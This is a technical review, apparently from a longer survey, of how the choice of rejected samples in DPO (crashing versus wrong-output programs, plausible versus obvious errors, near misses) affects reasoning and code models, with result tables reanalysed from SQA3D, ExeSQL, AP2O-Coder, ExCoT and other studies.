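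The questions come from SQA3D, a benchmark that covers 650 scanned indoor scenes. It has 26,623 training questions and 3,519 test questions, each with a description of where the viewer stands.

The procedure for writing programs extends LLM-TPC, an earlier system. In *Think-Program-reCtify*, He, Lin and colleagues (2024) had the model revise its plan and code whenever a program failed to execute. Song and colleagues keep this inner loop and add the outer one, in which the model is told that its answer was wrong. The outer loop needs the reference answer, so it runs only during data collection. At test time the model can still repair a program that crashes, but it cannot retry after a wrong answer.

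Most SQA3D questions take fewer than three simple reasoning steps. Song and colleagues therefore had a language model combine existing questions about the same viewpoint into harder ones, which added about 50% more questions. The model also wrote the reference answers to the new questions, and Song and colleagues don't describe checking them. A wrong reference answer doesn't affect which programs crash, but it can cause a correct program to be labelled a wrong-output negative.

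Song and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. SFT ran for 300 steps on the original questions and 1,550 on the extended set, using the successful attempts along with the earlier attempts and feedback that led to them. DPO then ran for only 100 steps, with β = 0.1 and one-twentieth of the SFT learning rate. If DPO used SFT's batch settings, it processed 1,600 or 3,200 pairs, depending on whether the stated batch size is a total or applies to each of the two processors.

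They ran each variant three times and say that they report the highest accuracy, along with a standard deviation:

| Training | Questions | Accuracy (%) | Standard deviation as printed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 59.83 | 0.027 |
| SFT | original | 60.11 | 0.017 |
| SFT, then DPO | original | 58.69 | 0.006 |
| SFT | extended | 58.40 | 0.018 |
| DPO without SFT | extended | 57.83 | 0.006 |
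| SFT, then DPO rejecting only crashes | extended | 58.40 | 0.017 |
| SFT, then DPO rejecting both types | extended | 62.11 | 0.035 |

### Why crash-only training might have scored lower

Dropping the wrong-output negatives lowered accuracy from 62.11% to 58.40%. Song and colleagues conclude that training only on code errors does little to improve the model's overall understanding of the reasoning process.

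The crash-only score equals the score after SFT alone, so DPO on crashes added nothing to final accuracy. Both scores are 1.43 points below the untrained model's. The full method's gain over the untrained model is 2.28 points, a fairer measure of what the whole procedure achieved.

Wrong-output negatives may have produced the entire gain, in which case training on them alone might match or beat the mixture. Alternatively, the two types may improve different parts of accuracy. We can't tell which explanation is right without testing a wrong-output-only set.

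The crash-only set was probably also smaller and covered different questions. If the model answers the bathroom question with the sink program, learns that the answer was wrong and then writes the correct program, the mixed set gets one pair and the crash-only set gets none, so the question drops out of crash-only training. If the model first writes a program that crashes, then the sink program and then the correct one, the mixed set gets two pairs and the crash-only set gets one. Song and colleagues don't give pair counts or say that they matched the sizes. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026), which applies DPO to information extraction, has a method that could help. It sets target proportions for omissions, false positives and replacements among the rejected answers, and fills gaps by making small edits to the correct answer.

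Crash-only training could also have made the code far more reliable without noticeably changing the final score. The test procedure lets the model try again after a crash, but a wrong output usually means it fails the question. Suppose that 20% of first programs crash and the model eventually repairs nine out of ten of them. Then 98% of questions end with a program that runs. Halving the crash rate raises this to 99%, which adds only 0.6 points of accuracy if 60% of the running programs are correct.

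An executability score for each variant would settle this, but Song and colleagues don't report one. The closest figure they give is that 82.3% of the full model's correct answers came in the first round, nearly 7% more than for LLM-TPC. That figure excludes questions the model got wrong, and they don't give an equivalent for the crash-only variant.

*DHRCL* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for code, gives a useful breakdown by assigning each program to exactly one of five outcomes: syntax error, runtime error, timeout, wrong answer or accepted. Training cut the share of programs with syntax errors from 8.0% to 4.8%, while runtime errors fell by 3.8 points to 5.9% and timeouts by 1.9 points to 2.9%. The trained model's programs passed 50.3% of the time, which leaves about 36% that ran and gave a wrong answer. These wrong answers made up nearly three-quarters of the remaining failures,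 so there was much more to gain from better reasoning than from fewer crashes.

The outer loop's feedback could weaken the wrong-output pairs. Telling the model that "yes" was the wrong answer to a yes/no question reveals the right answer. The next program only has to print "no", and the toilet program does that as well as the correct one, so either could become the chosen sample.

### How much of the gap could be noise

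With 3,519 test questions, an accuracy near 60% has a sampling error of about 0.8 points. The difference between two independent scores has a sampling error of about 1.2 points, and the gap of 3.71 is more than three times as large. Two specific models with these scores would therefore probably differ on other questions of the same kind. But this calculation ignores how much the score varies between training runs. The printed standard deviations should measure this, but their units are unclear.

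The standard deviation of 0.006 printed for two variants can't be in percentage points. If every answer counts as either right or wrong, the smallest nonzero standard deviation occurs when one of the three runs gets a single question more than the other two, and that is at least 0.013 points. If the values of 0.017 and 0.035 are percentage points, they correspond to about 0.6 and 1.2 questions. The three runs of each variant would then have been almost identical, and the gap would be beyond doubt.

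If the standard deviations are reported as fractions, they equal 1.7 percentage points for the crash-only variant and 3.5 for the mixed one. Each reported accuracy is the best of three runs, so the averages must be lower. Under the usual formula for a sample standard deviation, the mixed runs average between 58.1% and 60.1%, and the crash-only runs between 56.4% and 57.4%. The mixed set still has the higher average, by roughly 0.6 to 3.7 points.

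Reporting the maximum also favours the variant whose results vary more. The highest of three draws from a normal distribution is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. That is about 3.0 points for the mixed variant and 1.4 for the crash-only one, so reporting the maximum could alone account for 1.5 points of the gap. With variation on this scale, Song and colleagues would need about nine runs of each variant to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3.7 points.

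The fraction reading is also doubtful, because it gives the untrained model a standard deviation of 2.7 points. If only the random sampling of answers changes between runs, the standard deviation should be no more than about 0.8 points. Four of the six distinct accuracies, including 62.11%, don't correspond to any whole number of correct answers out of 3,519. They could be averages rather than maxima, or the evaluation may have left out a few questions. The mixed set's advantage is plausible, but its size is very uncertain.

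### The reversal on easier questions

On the original questions, DPO lowered accuracy from 60.11% to 58.69%. Song and colleagues' standard procedure rejects both programs that crash and programs that give wrong outputs, so including both types in the training set was evidently not enough to raise accuracy.

Their explanation is that the model learns only limited reasoning from simple questions, which leads DPO to learn a bias. Mislabelled programs could also explain the result. Suppose that a faulty tool or reference answer makes 10% of sound programs fail. If the model reasons wrongly on 10% of the easy questions, 9% of all its programs are sound but fail, and at most 10% fail because of bad reasoning, so nearly half of the wrong-output negatives are sound programs. If it reasons wrongly on 40% of the hard questions, 6% of its programs are sound but fail and at most 40% fail because of bad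 reasoning, so only about 13% of the wrong-output negatives are sound. The unchecked reference answers in the extended set would reduce this advantage of hard questions.

DPO also started from different accuracies on the two sets. SFT on the original questions raised accuracy by 0.28 points, but SFT on the extended set lowered it by 1.43. Part of DPO's gain on the extended set may therefore be accuracy that SFT had lost. Only two of the six trained variants beat the untrained model, one of them by 0.28 points.

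### Crash-only training for database queries

Rejecting only crashes worked better in *ExeSQL* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The paper trained DeepSeek-Coder 7B to write queries in SQL, the standard database language, which has several dialects. The model wrote eight candidate queries per question. The paper defines the chosen pool as queries that execute successfully and the rejected pool as queries that fail to execute, so a chosen query doesn't have to return the right result.

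After SFT, DPO on about 8,000 such pairs changed the share of correct results as follows:

| Dialect | After SFT | After SFT and DPO | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PostgreSQL | 71.36 | 71.98 | 0.62 |
| MySQL | 70.34 | 72.86 | 2.52 |
| Oracle | 65.86 | 69.35 | 3.49 |

The PostgreSQL gain is within sampling error, but sampling error would not easily explain the other two. The average score on deliberately altered databases and queries also rose, from 58.85 to 60.60. But Zhang, Yang and colleagues added the SFT loss to the DPO loss with a weight of 1, so some of the improvement may come from further imitation of the chosen queries. They also didn't train a variant on queries that ran but returned the wrong result.

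Two features of the task probably explain why crashes were more useful here than in the room questions. First, learning a dialect largely means learning which queries the database accepts. MySQL in its strict mode, for example, rejects a query that mixes an average with an ungrouped column, although SQLite runs it. On the Spider benchmark, GPT-4o answered about 71% of the questions correctly in SQLite but only 55% in PostgreSQL. Second, the model gets no error messages at test time, so a query that fails stays wrong. The value of execution-error negatives depends on how often the model's code crashes and whether the model can try again.

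### Rejecting one error type at a time

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *AP2O-Coder*, changed the order in which the model meets different errors, while drawing on the same pool of failures. Their method has four steps:

1. The model writes many answers to each programming problem, and unit tests separate passes from failures.
2. The Python interpreter labels each failure by type, such as `SyntaxError`, `IndexError` or "wrong result", and the method ranks the types by frequency.
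3. DPO works through the failures in that order, pairing each with a randomly drawn passing answer to the same problem. The order can run from frequent to rare or from rare to frequent.
4. At intervals, the model answers a small set of validation problems. The method notes which error types still occur and adds old training failures of those types, in proportion, to the current batch of rejected samples. This is the replay step.

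The main training set had 384 problems from MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks, and the validation set had another 90. The table gives the percentage of test problems that Qwen2.5-Coder 7B solved on its first attempt, averaged over three training runs:

| Training | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 81.8 | 18.3 |
| SFT | 82.4 | 18.2 |
| DPO, all error types shuffled | 83.5 | 18.4 |
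| Frequent errors first, with replay | 85.4 | 19.0 |
| Rare errors first, with replay | 84.9 | 18.8 |
| Frequent errors first, no replay | 82.1 | 18.5 |
| Rare errors first, no replay | 82.7 | 18.4 |

On MBPP, training on the error types one at a time without replay gave worse results than shuffling them, regardless of their order. This is the most direct evidence that a model should keep seeing several error types throughout DPO, but it is modest because MBPP has only a few hundred test problems, and a difference of 1.4 points amounts to a handful of them. On LiveCodeBench, the two methods scored almost the same.

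The weight in the DPO gradient may explain why replay could matter. If training on `IndexError` undoes something the model learned from wrong results, the margins on the earlier pairs shrink and their weights rise. In a shuffled set, the model soon sees those pairs again and the larger weight pushes it back towards what it had learned, but in a strict sequence it never sees them again, so the larger weight has no effect.

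However, replay changes the amount of data as well as its variety. The number of replayed failures equals the number in the current slice, so each update step has twice as many rejected samples to draw on. Replay also concentrates on the model's current weaknesses, and Zhang, Xia and colleagues don't report a variant that replays the same number of failures at random. A variant that kept drawing new pairs during training, without sorting them by type, scored 83.7 on MBPP, so new pairings alone don't explain the 85.4.

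### Do wrong results return, or do crashes turn into them?

Zhang, Xia and colleagues also tracked errors on the 90 validation problems while training the model on error types from frequent to rare. At the start, the model failed 19 problems, mostly with wrong results. Wrong results fell quickly while training focused on them, though rarer errors may have become slightly more common. When training moved on to the rarer errors, wrong results rose again. With replay, both kinds then declined, and `IndexError` had disappeared by step 200.

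Wrong results can return without any forgetting, because each program has only one outcome. If training removes a program's crash but not the mistake in its reasoning, the program may now run to the end and print the wrong result. Suppose the 19 failures are 12 wrong results and 7 crashes, and training gets 4 of the crashing programs to run without making them correct. Wrong results rise to 16, but the model solves as many problems as before.

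Forgetting would raise the total number of failures, whereas conversion would leave it unchanged, so the total can distinguish the two explanations. The higher MBPP scores with replay suggest forgetting, because conversion alone would not reduce the number of correct answers. But with 19 failures, a change in one or two programs can make an error type disappear or reappear.

The labels are also uneven, because the interpreter distinguishes many kinds of crash but puts every reasoning mistake that produces an output into a single category. A program with a reversed condition and one based on a misreading of the whole task both count as "wrong result". For SQL, *EXPO-SQL* (2026) makes finer distinctions by tracing which clause of an executable query made its result wrong.

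Shuffled DPO can also have side effects on particular error types. On the test problems, the other training methods that Zhang, Xia and colleagues compared removed some errors but sometimes made `ValueError` more frequent or introduced `KeyError`, which the original model had not produced. Their own method reduced the error counts without adding new types. *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) similarly counts the errors that DPO fixed and introduced in text-to-SQL.

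### The best order depends on the model

The choice between frequent-first and rare-first mattered most for small models. These are the results on HumanEval for the Qwen2.5-Coder family, with replay in both ordered versions:

| Model size | Shuffled DPO | Rare errors first | Frequent errors first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 billion | 56.8 | 61.5 | 56.5 |
| 1.5 billion | 73.2 | 76.3 | 71.7 |
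| 3 billion | 84.5 | 85.7 | 86.3 |
| 7 billion | 87.9 | 88.1 | 88.9 |
| 14 billion | 90.8 | 90.8 | 91.4 |
| 32 billion | 91.0 | 91.8 | 92.2 |

For the two smallest models, starting with frequent errors was no better than shuffling, and starting with rare ones was clearly better. For models with 3 billion parameters or more, starting with frequent errors had a small lead, which at the larger sizes was less than one problem out of 164.

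The crossover came at different sizes in other model families, between 7 and 13 billion parameters for CodeLlama and between 1.3 and 6.7 billion for DeepSeek-Coder. When Zhang, Xia and colleagues trained on TACO, another programming dataset, rare-first was slightly better even for models of 3 billion parameters or more. It was also better for general-purpose models of around 7 billion parameters, which are weaker at code than specialised models of that size. Ability at the task therefore seems to matter more than size.

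Their explanation for strong models is that frequent-first training ends with the rare errors, which gives the model more variety late in training. This doesn't explain the small models' results. They also warn in the same passage that rare-first training risks poor generalisation in weak models, yet the small models scored higher with that order.

These results don't show whether DPO should reject crashes before wrong outputs, because the order depends on how often each error occurs in a given model. The 7-billion-parameter model failed mostly with wrong results, so ranking by frequency put wrong outputs first. A much weaker model might fail mostly with syntax errors, and the same rule would then put crashes first. Anyone using the method should also choose the order on validation problems, because picking the better of two orders by test score gives the method two chances to beat a baseline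 that had only one.

### Mixed error types outside code

One other study, *SeaPO* (Rao, Liao and colleagues, 2025), compares single error types with mixtures, although its answers are not executed programs. The researchers had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rewrite good answers to general prompts so that they contained a specific fault: flawed logic, a factual or calculation error, or invented content. They then trained the model with KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from answers labelled individually as good or bad rather than in pairs. The mixed sets contained each error type in equal proportion.

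The scores below are averages over seven measures of mathematics, reasoning, coding, knowledge and truthfulness. The last column is the plain average of the scores that the component types achieved separately:

| Faults in the rejected answers | Average score | Average of the separate types |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logic | 69.1 | – |
| Factual or calculation errors | 68.3 | – |
| Invented content | 69.9 | – |
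| Logic and factual | 68.6 | 68.7 |
| Logic and invented | 70.7 | 69.5 |
| Factual and invented | 70.2 | 69.1 |
| All three | 70.2 | 69.1 |

The untrained model scored 64.3, and training it to reject answers rewritten to include errors of no specified type raised the score to 68.5. Most of the gain therefore came from having worse answers to reject, regardless of the type of error. The mixture of logic and factual errors scored between its two components, as the gradient analysis predicts for the start of training. The three mixtures with invented content beat all their components by 0.3 to 0.8 points.

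The individual measures are much less regular than the averages. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, logic errors alone gave 71.8 and factual errors alone 69.6, but the two together gave 79.8. On one of the two truthfulness measures, the same mixture scored 52.6, below the 59.5 and 57.8 for the two error types alone. Mixing may have strong and opposite effects on different measures, but large variation between training runs could produce the same pattern. Rao and colleagues mention only one random seed, so there is no way to tell. The answers with invented content also tended to be noticeably shorter, so the effect of the fault is hard to separate from the effect of length.

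Rao and colleagues repeated the comparison with DPO only for the set with all three error types, where the average was 69.4 instead of 70.2. On HumanEval, the trained models all scored between 87.6 and 89.6, compared with 88.7 for the untrained model. They treat differences of up to two points on that benchmark as random, so their results give no reason to prefer a mixture to any single type for code.

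## Comparisons of obvious and plausible errors

Whether a program crashes doesn't determine how easy its error is to spot. The sink program from the bathroom example runs, but anyone who reads it next to the question can see that it looks up the wrong object. A program that calls an invented tool such as `relate_viewer` crashes, yet it looks fine to a reader who doesn't know the list of tools. Whether harder-to-spot errors teach a model more is therefore a separate question from whether to use crashes or wrong outputs as rejected samples in DPO.

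Researchers use different measures of how hard an error is to spot. Some ask another model how convincing the answer is, and others count the edits needed to turn it into a correct one. These measures can give different results. For example, a wrong database query can take a completely different approach from the correct query, which puts it many edits away, and still convince most readers.

### Training a model to be convincingly wrong

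The most elaborate attempt to produce convincing errors is Plausible Negative Samples, a method that Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, applied to mathematics. The difficulty is that a model that reasons well usually reaches the right answer, while its failed attempts often contain mistakes that are easy to see. They therefore trained a separate model to write good-looking solutions with wrong answers. The procedure runs as follows:

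1. Sample several solutions to each training problem, and train a reward model with 4 billion parameters to score correct solutions above incorrect ones.
2. Train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning with a reward that favours wrong answers. A malformed solution gets −1, a well-formed solution with the right answer gets between 0 and 0.5, and a well-formed solution with a wrong answer gets between 1 and 2. Wrong solutions earn more if the reward model scores them highly and if a language model rates their reasoning as relevant and consistent.
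3. Sample solutions from the model that DPO is going to train, and keep the correct ones as chosen answers.
4. Sample wrong solutions from the model trained in step 2, use them as rejected answers, and run DPO for one pass through the data.

The format check prevents the model in step 2 from avoiding the right answer by leaving out the final answer. A well-formed solution must have a marked reasoning section followed by a non-empty boxed answer, and a language model must confirm that the solution contains real derivations.

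Di and colleagues' reward model scores the resulting solutions almost as highly as correct ones, and far above ordinary failed attempts. This is weak evidence that the solutions are convincing, because the same reward model helped train the model that wrote them. In a separate test on pairs of solutions, it picked the correct one 81% of the time, so it sometimes scores a wrong solution above a correct one.

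The plausible solutions also contained different kinds of mistakes from the ordinary failures. An automatic annotator found mostly false facts and misused theorems or definitions in the plausible solutions, and mostly faulty logic in the ordinary failures. If plausible negatives work better, the reason could be the kinds of mistakes they contain rather than their plausibility.

### Gains of about half a point

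Di and colleagues tested three models that had already gone through reinforcement learning. They used five mathematics benchmarks and two sets of science questions. These are the averages they print, with the gain of plausible negatives over reinforcement learning recalculated in the last column:

| Model | Reinforcement learning alone | Then DPO, ordinary negatives | Then DPO, plausible negatives | Recalculated gain |
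| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.43 | 38.86 | 39.89 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.14 | 28.28 | 32.69 | 0.63 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.53 | 24.01 | 24.77 | 0.28 |

The recalculation is necessary because each printed average is the sum of seven scores divided by eight. The error doesn't affect the ranking, but it makes all the averages and differences too small.

The abstract gives an average improvement of 2.03% over models trained by reinforcement learning, but no result in the paper matches this. The three improvements are 1.2%, 1.7% and 1.0% as relative gains. The closest figure is a gain of 2.0 points when DPO with plausible negatives starts from the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, without reinforcement learning.

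A gain of half a point is small compared with how much the individual benchmarks moved. For the 7-billion-parameter model, plausible negatives raised the score on one set of science questions by 4.8 points and on the 2024 AIME competition by 3.7, but lowered it on three of the other benchmarks by 1.2 to 3.5 points. AIME has only 30 problems, so with ten attempts at each, the 3.7-point gain amounts to 44 correct attempts out of 300 instead of 33.

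Part of the apparent harm from ordinary negatives in the table comes from a single benchmark, GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 difficult four-option science questions. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and the Llama model both scored exactly 21.21% on it after training with ordinary negatives. That is below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests a problem with how the models gave their answers, or how the evaluation read them, more than a loss of reasoning. Without GPQA, the Llama model does best with ordinary negatives, averaging 28.5, compared with 27.8 with plausible ones and 27.6 with reinforcement learning alone. The small Qwen model still does worse with ordinary negatives.

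### What happens without the format check

In their ablations, Di and colleagues removed one part of the reward at a time, generated new rejected solutions and ran DPO on the original 7-billion-parameter model:

| Rejected solutions | Mathematics average | Science average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (model before DPO) | 33.28 | 57.93 |
| Full method | 34.53 | 61.83 |
| No reward-model score | 32.32 | 59.42 |
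| No format requirement | 31.54 | 55.65 |
| No wrong-answer requirement | 26.99 | 49.76 |

When rejected solutions were not required to have wrong answers, many of them were probably correct, and the mathematics average fell more than six points below its starting value. A code pipeline can also reject correct programs if a test or tool is faulty. Unlike correct-answer solutions deliberately selected as negatives, these solutions may contain reasoning as good as that in the chosen ones.

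Without the format requirement, the average fell 1.74 points below that of the model before DPO, which suggests that malformed negatives can be worse than no DPO. A model that already formats its answers well has little to learn from rejected answers that lack a box, and training against such unlikely text could trigger Ren and Sutherland's squeezing effect.

In code, the result is mainly evidence against using artificial syntax errors as rejected samples, not against using crashes that the model produces on its own. Di and colleagues don't report how many of the rejected solutions in this ablation were malformed.

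The comparison most relevant to plausibility removes the reward-model score. The rejected solutions still had the right format and a wrong answer, but training did less to make them look correct. Using them gave a mathematics average 2.2 points lower than the full method. This supports the idea that models learn more from convincing errors, although two of the five benchmarks in that average are AIME competitions with only 30 problems each.

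### Near misses in multiple-choice questions

The idea that near misses are especially instructive goes back to Patrick Winston's 1970 work on concept learning. Hamdan and Yuret (2025) tested it in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* with a method that isolates the effect of wrong answers. They trained one copy of Mistral-7B to imitate correct answers to school science questions and another to imitate wrong ones. To answer a test question, they scored each option by its log-probability under the first copy minus its log-probability under the second.

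Using only the first copy gave 66% accuracy, and using both gave 81%. Hamdan and Yuret then changed the source of the wrong answers. For the question "Which substance is a compound?", a near miss was "salt water", another option for the same question. An irrelevant answer came from a different science question, and an unrelated one, such as "is playing the piano", came from a different benchmark. Near misses worked best, but unrelated answers still brought accuracy to about 70%, so part of the benefit did not depend on the specific mistake. Cai and colleagues saw something similar when they trained models to reject programs with shuffled tokens.

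Hamdan and Yuret think the wrong answers help the model use knowledge it already has. The second copy may instead learn to recognise how question writers phrase wrong options, which would give near misses an advantage because the test options come from the same source. The method also can't easily generate text, so its results provide little evidence about whether a model would write better programs.

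### Hard negatives from a verifier

Lu, Zhu and Yu (2025), in *Hard Negative Sample–Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models*, looked for near misses in a large pool of existing solutions. In one example, the problem is to find a customer's change from $20 after buying four notebooks at $3 each with a 10% discount. The rejected solution has the correct discounted price of $10.80, but then subtracts the undiscounted $12 from $20, giving $8.00 instead of $9.20.

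Lu and colleagues built a verifier to find such solutions automatically. It scores six kinds of error, including contradictions between steps, missing steps and a wrong final answer, and combines the scores into a weighted total called wrongness. The notebook solution scores about 0.37, mostly because of its wrong answer and the contradiction between its last two steps. The filter accepts solutions that score between 0.3 and 0.7 if they also have a clear fault in structure or logic. It produced roughly 10,000 pairs from about 600,000 solutions.

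They compared these pairs with random pairs of right and wrong solutions on three models with 1.5 billion parameters:

| Starting model | MATH: before DPO | MATH: random pairs | MATH: hard negatives | GSM8K: random pairs | GSM8K: hard negatives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct | 55.3 | 54.5 | 57.2 | 72.6 | 74.2 |
| The same after SFT | 65.2 | 64.1 | 67.1 | 77.1 | 80.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct | 76.2 | 75.3 | 77.7 | 84.0 | 86.2 |

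Hard negatives were better by 1.6 to 3.0 points in every comparison. Lu and colleagues trained each variant with three or five random seeds, and all standard deviations were 0.7 points or less, so the differences are unlikely to be noise.

The gain could come from better chosen solutions as much as from harder rejected ones, because the verifier also selected the chosen solutions and favoured those with coherent steps. In the random pairs, a chosen solution only had to end in the right answer, so some may have reached it through faulty reasoning. Lu and colleagues attribute the losses on MATH to such pairs.

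They also weighted the pairs unequally, in a way that partly works against the selection. The weighting favours solutions that are more wrong and that the model is less confident about, whereas the selection favours nearly right solutions that the model is confident about. A run with the selected pairs and equal weights would have shown whether the selection or the weighting mattered.

*LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* (2025) also supports using hard negatives. In repeated rounds of DPO with Mathstral-7B, harder wrong answers led to higher accuracy on GSM8K. In a separate experiment on general instructions, lowering the sampling temperature, which makes a model choose its most likely words more often, produced harder negatives and a better model. But at very low temperatures, the answers became too similar and performance dropped.

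### Random digits in correct solutions

*PORT* (Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid, 2025) used a much cruder method that did surprisingly well. It replaced every digit in a step of a correct GSM8K solution with a random one, so "4 × 3 = 12" might become "7 × 1 = 58". The altered step keeps the words and layout of the correct one, but its arithmetic is obviously wrong to anyone who checks it.

The alternative was to let a weaker language model write the wrong step, which should give more natural mistakes. Because the weaker model sometimes wrote a correct step, Lahlou and colleagues randomised the digits in its output as well. They trained Falcon2-11B with DPO on each set:

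| Rejected steps | GSM8K | AQuA | ARC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (SFT only) | 55.43 | 30.71 | 75.60 |
| Correct step with random digits | 58.91 | 35.04 | 76.02 |
| Step by Gemma-2B | 53.68 | 29.92 | 75.94 |
| Step by Llama-7B | 56.10 | 30.71 | 77.05 |
| Random digits and Llama-7B together | 56.55 | 32.68 | 77.47 |

The model trained with random digits solved 37 more of the 1,319 GSM8K problems than the one trained with Llama-7B steps, a difference of 2.8 points. One such difference could be chance, but random digits also did better when Lahlou and colleagues trained Mistral-7B instead, and when they took the training problems from AQuA, a harder set of algebra questions.

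One explanation is that with random digits, the two texts always first differ at a number, so the training signal falls on the calculation. A step written by another model also differs from the correct one in wording, and DPO can lower the loss by learning that difference in style. Natural-looking mistakes may therefore be less useful than absurd ones if their style shows that another model wrote them.

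Training on the mixed set, which had twice as many rejected steps, gave lower scores than training on random digits alone on the two mathematics tests and a higher score on ARC, a set of science questions. Training on diverse negatives may transfer better to other subjects, as Lahlou and colleagues suggest, but the gain on ARC is 1.45 points on 1,172 questions, which is close to the sampling error.

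### Dissimilar pairs for database queries

In *ExCoT*, Zhai, Xu and colleagues (2025) chose rejected samples that were very different from the correct solutions, rather than near misses. They trained Llama-3.1 70B to reason in words and then write an SQL query. For the first round of DPO, GPT-4o wrote up to 32 solutions per question, and they ran each query to see whether it returned the right result. They then paired the correct and incorrect solutions that differed by the most edits, reasoning that a large contrast makes the preference clearer to the model and exposes its most glaring mistakes.

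In the next round, the model wrote its own solutions, and Zhai and colleagues favoured pairs of solutions that differed by only a few edits. They reasoned that a partly trained model makes subtler mistakes, which near misses would help to correct.

They tested both choices on the BIRD benchmark. The first two columns of figures are theirs, and the last divides one by the other:

| Training | Correct (%) | Ran without error (%) | Correct among those that ran (%) |
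| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT, before DPO | 58.14 | 91.20 | 63.8 |
| GPT-4o's solutions, nearest pairs | 61.99 | 98.70 | 62.8 |
| GPT-4o's solutions, random pairs | 64.08 | 98.31 | 65.2 |
| GPT-4o's solutions, furthest pairs | 66.30 | 98.50 | 67.3 |
| Model's own solutions, nearest pairs | 67.21 | 97.72 | 68.8 |
| Model's own solutions, random pairs | 66.36 | 97.65 | 68.0 |
| Model's own solutions, furthest pairs | 66.95 | 98.31 | 68.1 |

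In the first round, which used GPT-4o's solutions, the furthest pairs beat the nearest ones by 4.3 points, or about 66 of roughly 1,500 questions. This is fairly good evidence for dissimilar pairs. In the second round, which used the model's own solutions, the nearest pairs led by only 0.26 points, or about four questions, which is negligible evidence for near misses.

The last column shows a pattern that Zhai and colleagues don't discuss. In the first round, all three ways of pairing made nearly every query run, but the share of running queries that were correct differed. With the nearest pairs, that share was slightly lower than before DPO, so the whole gain in accuracy came from more queries running. Perhaps many of the nearest rejected queries contained a small slip, such as a wrong column name, that stopped them from running.

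This breakdown doesn't account for question difficulty. The queries that started running after DPO probably belonged to harder questions, which would lower the share of correct ones even if the model reasoned just as well as before. But that should affect all three variants about equally, so the 4.5-point difference between the nearest and furthest pairs still needs an explanation.

A large edit distance doesn't mean an error is obvious. GPT-4o wrote both solutions in each pair, and its wrong solutions may have been convincing even when they looked nothing like the correct ones. ExCoT is therefore evidence against pairs whose texts differ little, which should also cause trouble, based on the DPO gradient. It doesn't contradict the results of Di and colleagues, whose plausible solutions were independent of the chosen ones and probably differed from them in many places.

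### When convincing code errors made DPO fail

*Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest warning for code. The researchers wanted small models to stop inventing names when filling a gap in existing code. Three strong models, including GPT-5.5, created the rejected lines by altering lines written by developers. Each rejected line contained an invented method, a false argument, an undefined variable or an import of something that doesn't exist, and it had to look natural in its context.

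Many of these errors would crash a Python program, so most of the rejected lines are both plausible negatives and potential execution-error negatives. Erfanian and colleagues did not run them, because code with a gap in the middle often can't run and has no tests.

They trained two Qwen2.5-Coder models on about 100,000 such pairs. The table gives the percentage of 1,950 gaps that each model filled with exactly the developer's text:

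| Training | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 45.9 | 42.9 |
| SFT on the developers' lines | 58.7 | 61.7 |
| ORPO on the pairs | 59.7 | 62.4 |
| DPO on the pairs | 13.3 | 24.2 |

ORPO adds a term to the imitation loss that compares the two answers. It beat SFT by a point or less, so training on the rejected lines added little to training on the developers' lines alone. DPO on the same pairs made both models far worse than they were at the start.

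Erfanian and colleagues attribute this to models that kept writing past the end of the gap. But that seems to explain only a small part of the problem, because the DPO scores rose only to 16.9 and 25.8 when they cut each answer to the right number of lines. Exact matching can also penalise a line that is as good as the developer's but worded differently. Such harmless rewording can't explain most of the loss, because the average similarity to the developer's text also fell sharply, from 0.63 to 0.36 for the larger model.

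These results would fit likelihood displacement, in which the chosen answer loses probability along with the rejected one, since the two lines often differ in a single name. Lin and Han also found that DPO gained almost nothing from minimally edited pairs in mathematics. ORPO's imitation term keeps raising the probability of the chosen line, which would explain why ORPO avoided the collapse.

Another result also favours difficulty. Erfanian and colleagues asked three language models to judge each false line and recorded how many accepted it as correct. Gaps made better training data when more judges accepted their false lines. However, this experiment used SFT, so the false lines were not in the training data. It therefore shows that difficult gaps are worth training on, but not that convincing errors make good rejected samples.

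### Does β favour one kind of pair?

Most of these comparisons use a single value of β for both kinds of negative, and this may not be fair to both. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ξ-DPO*, reproduce win rates from an earlier study that varied β for pairs with small and large differences in reward:

| Difference between the two answers | β = 0.1 | β = 0.3 | β = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 43.0 | 37.0 | 33.0 |
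| Large | 7.0 | 28.0 | 31.0 |

At β = 0.1, pairs with a small difference give far better results than pairs with a large one, but at β = 0.5 the results are almost the same. Fan and colleagues explain that a larger β gives almost no gradient weight to pairs the model already separates well, so training concentrates on pairs it ranks in the wrong order.

These are win rates in judged comparisons, so the numbers may not apply to code or mathematics. Lu and colleagues also used β = 0.1 for both their random and their hard pairs, which may have put the random pairs at a disadvantage. A fair comparison would tune β separately for each set.

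### Who wrote the rejected answer?

Plausible errors often come from a different model than ordinary ones, so comparing them can end up comparing the models instead of the errors. In the study by Di and colleagues, the chosen solutions came from the model in training, while a separate model wrote the plausible negatives, so DPO could partly have taught the model to prefer its own style. This is less likely to be the main explanation because another of their baselines also used a separate model to write the rejected solutions, but trained it only on a language model's quality ratings, and that baseline scored below plausible negatives on all three models.

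Miao and colleagues (2024) advise using the model's own programs because of an experiment in which they swapped the training pairs of two code models. DeepSeek-Coder did worse with CodeQwen1.5's pairs. CodeQwen1.5 was less sensitive, solving 141 HumanEval problems with DeepSeek-Coder's pairs and 144 with its own. The swap changed both the chosen and the rejected programs, so the experiment can't show which change mattered.

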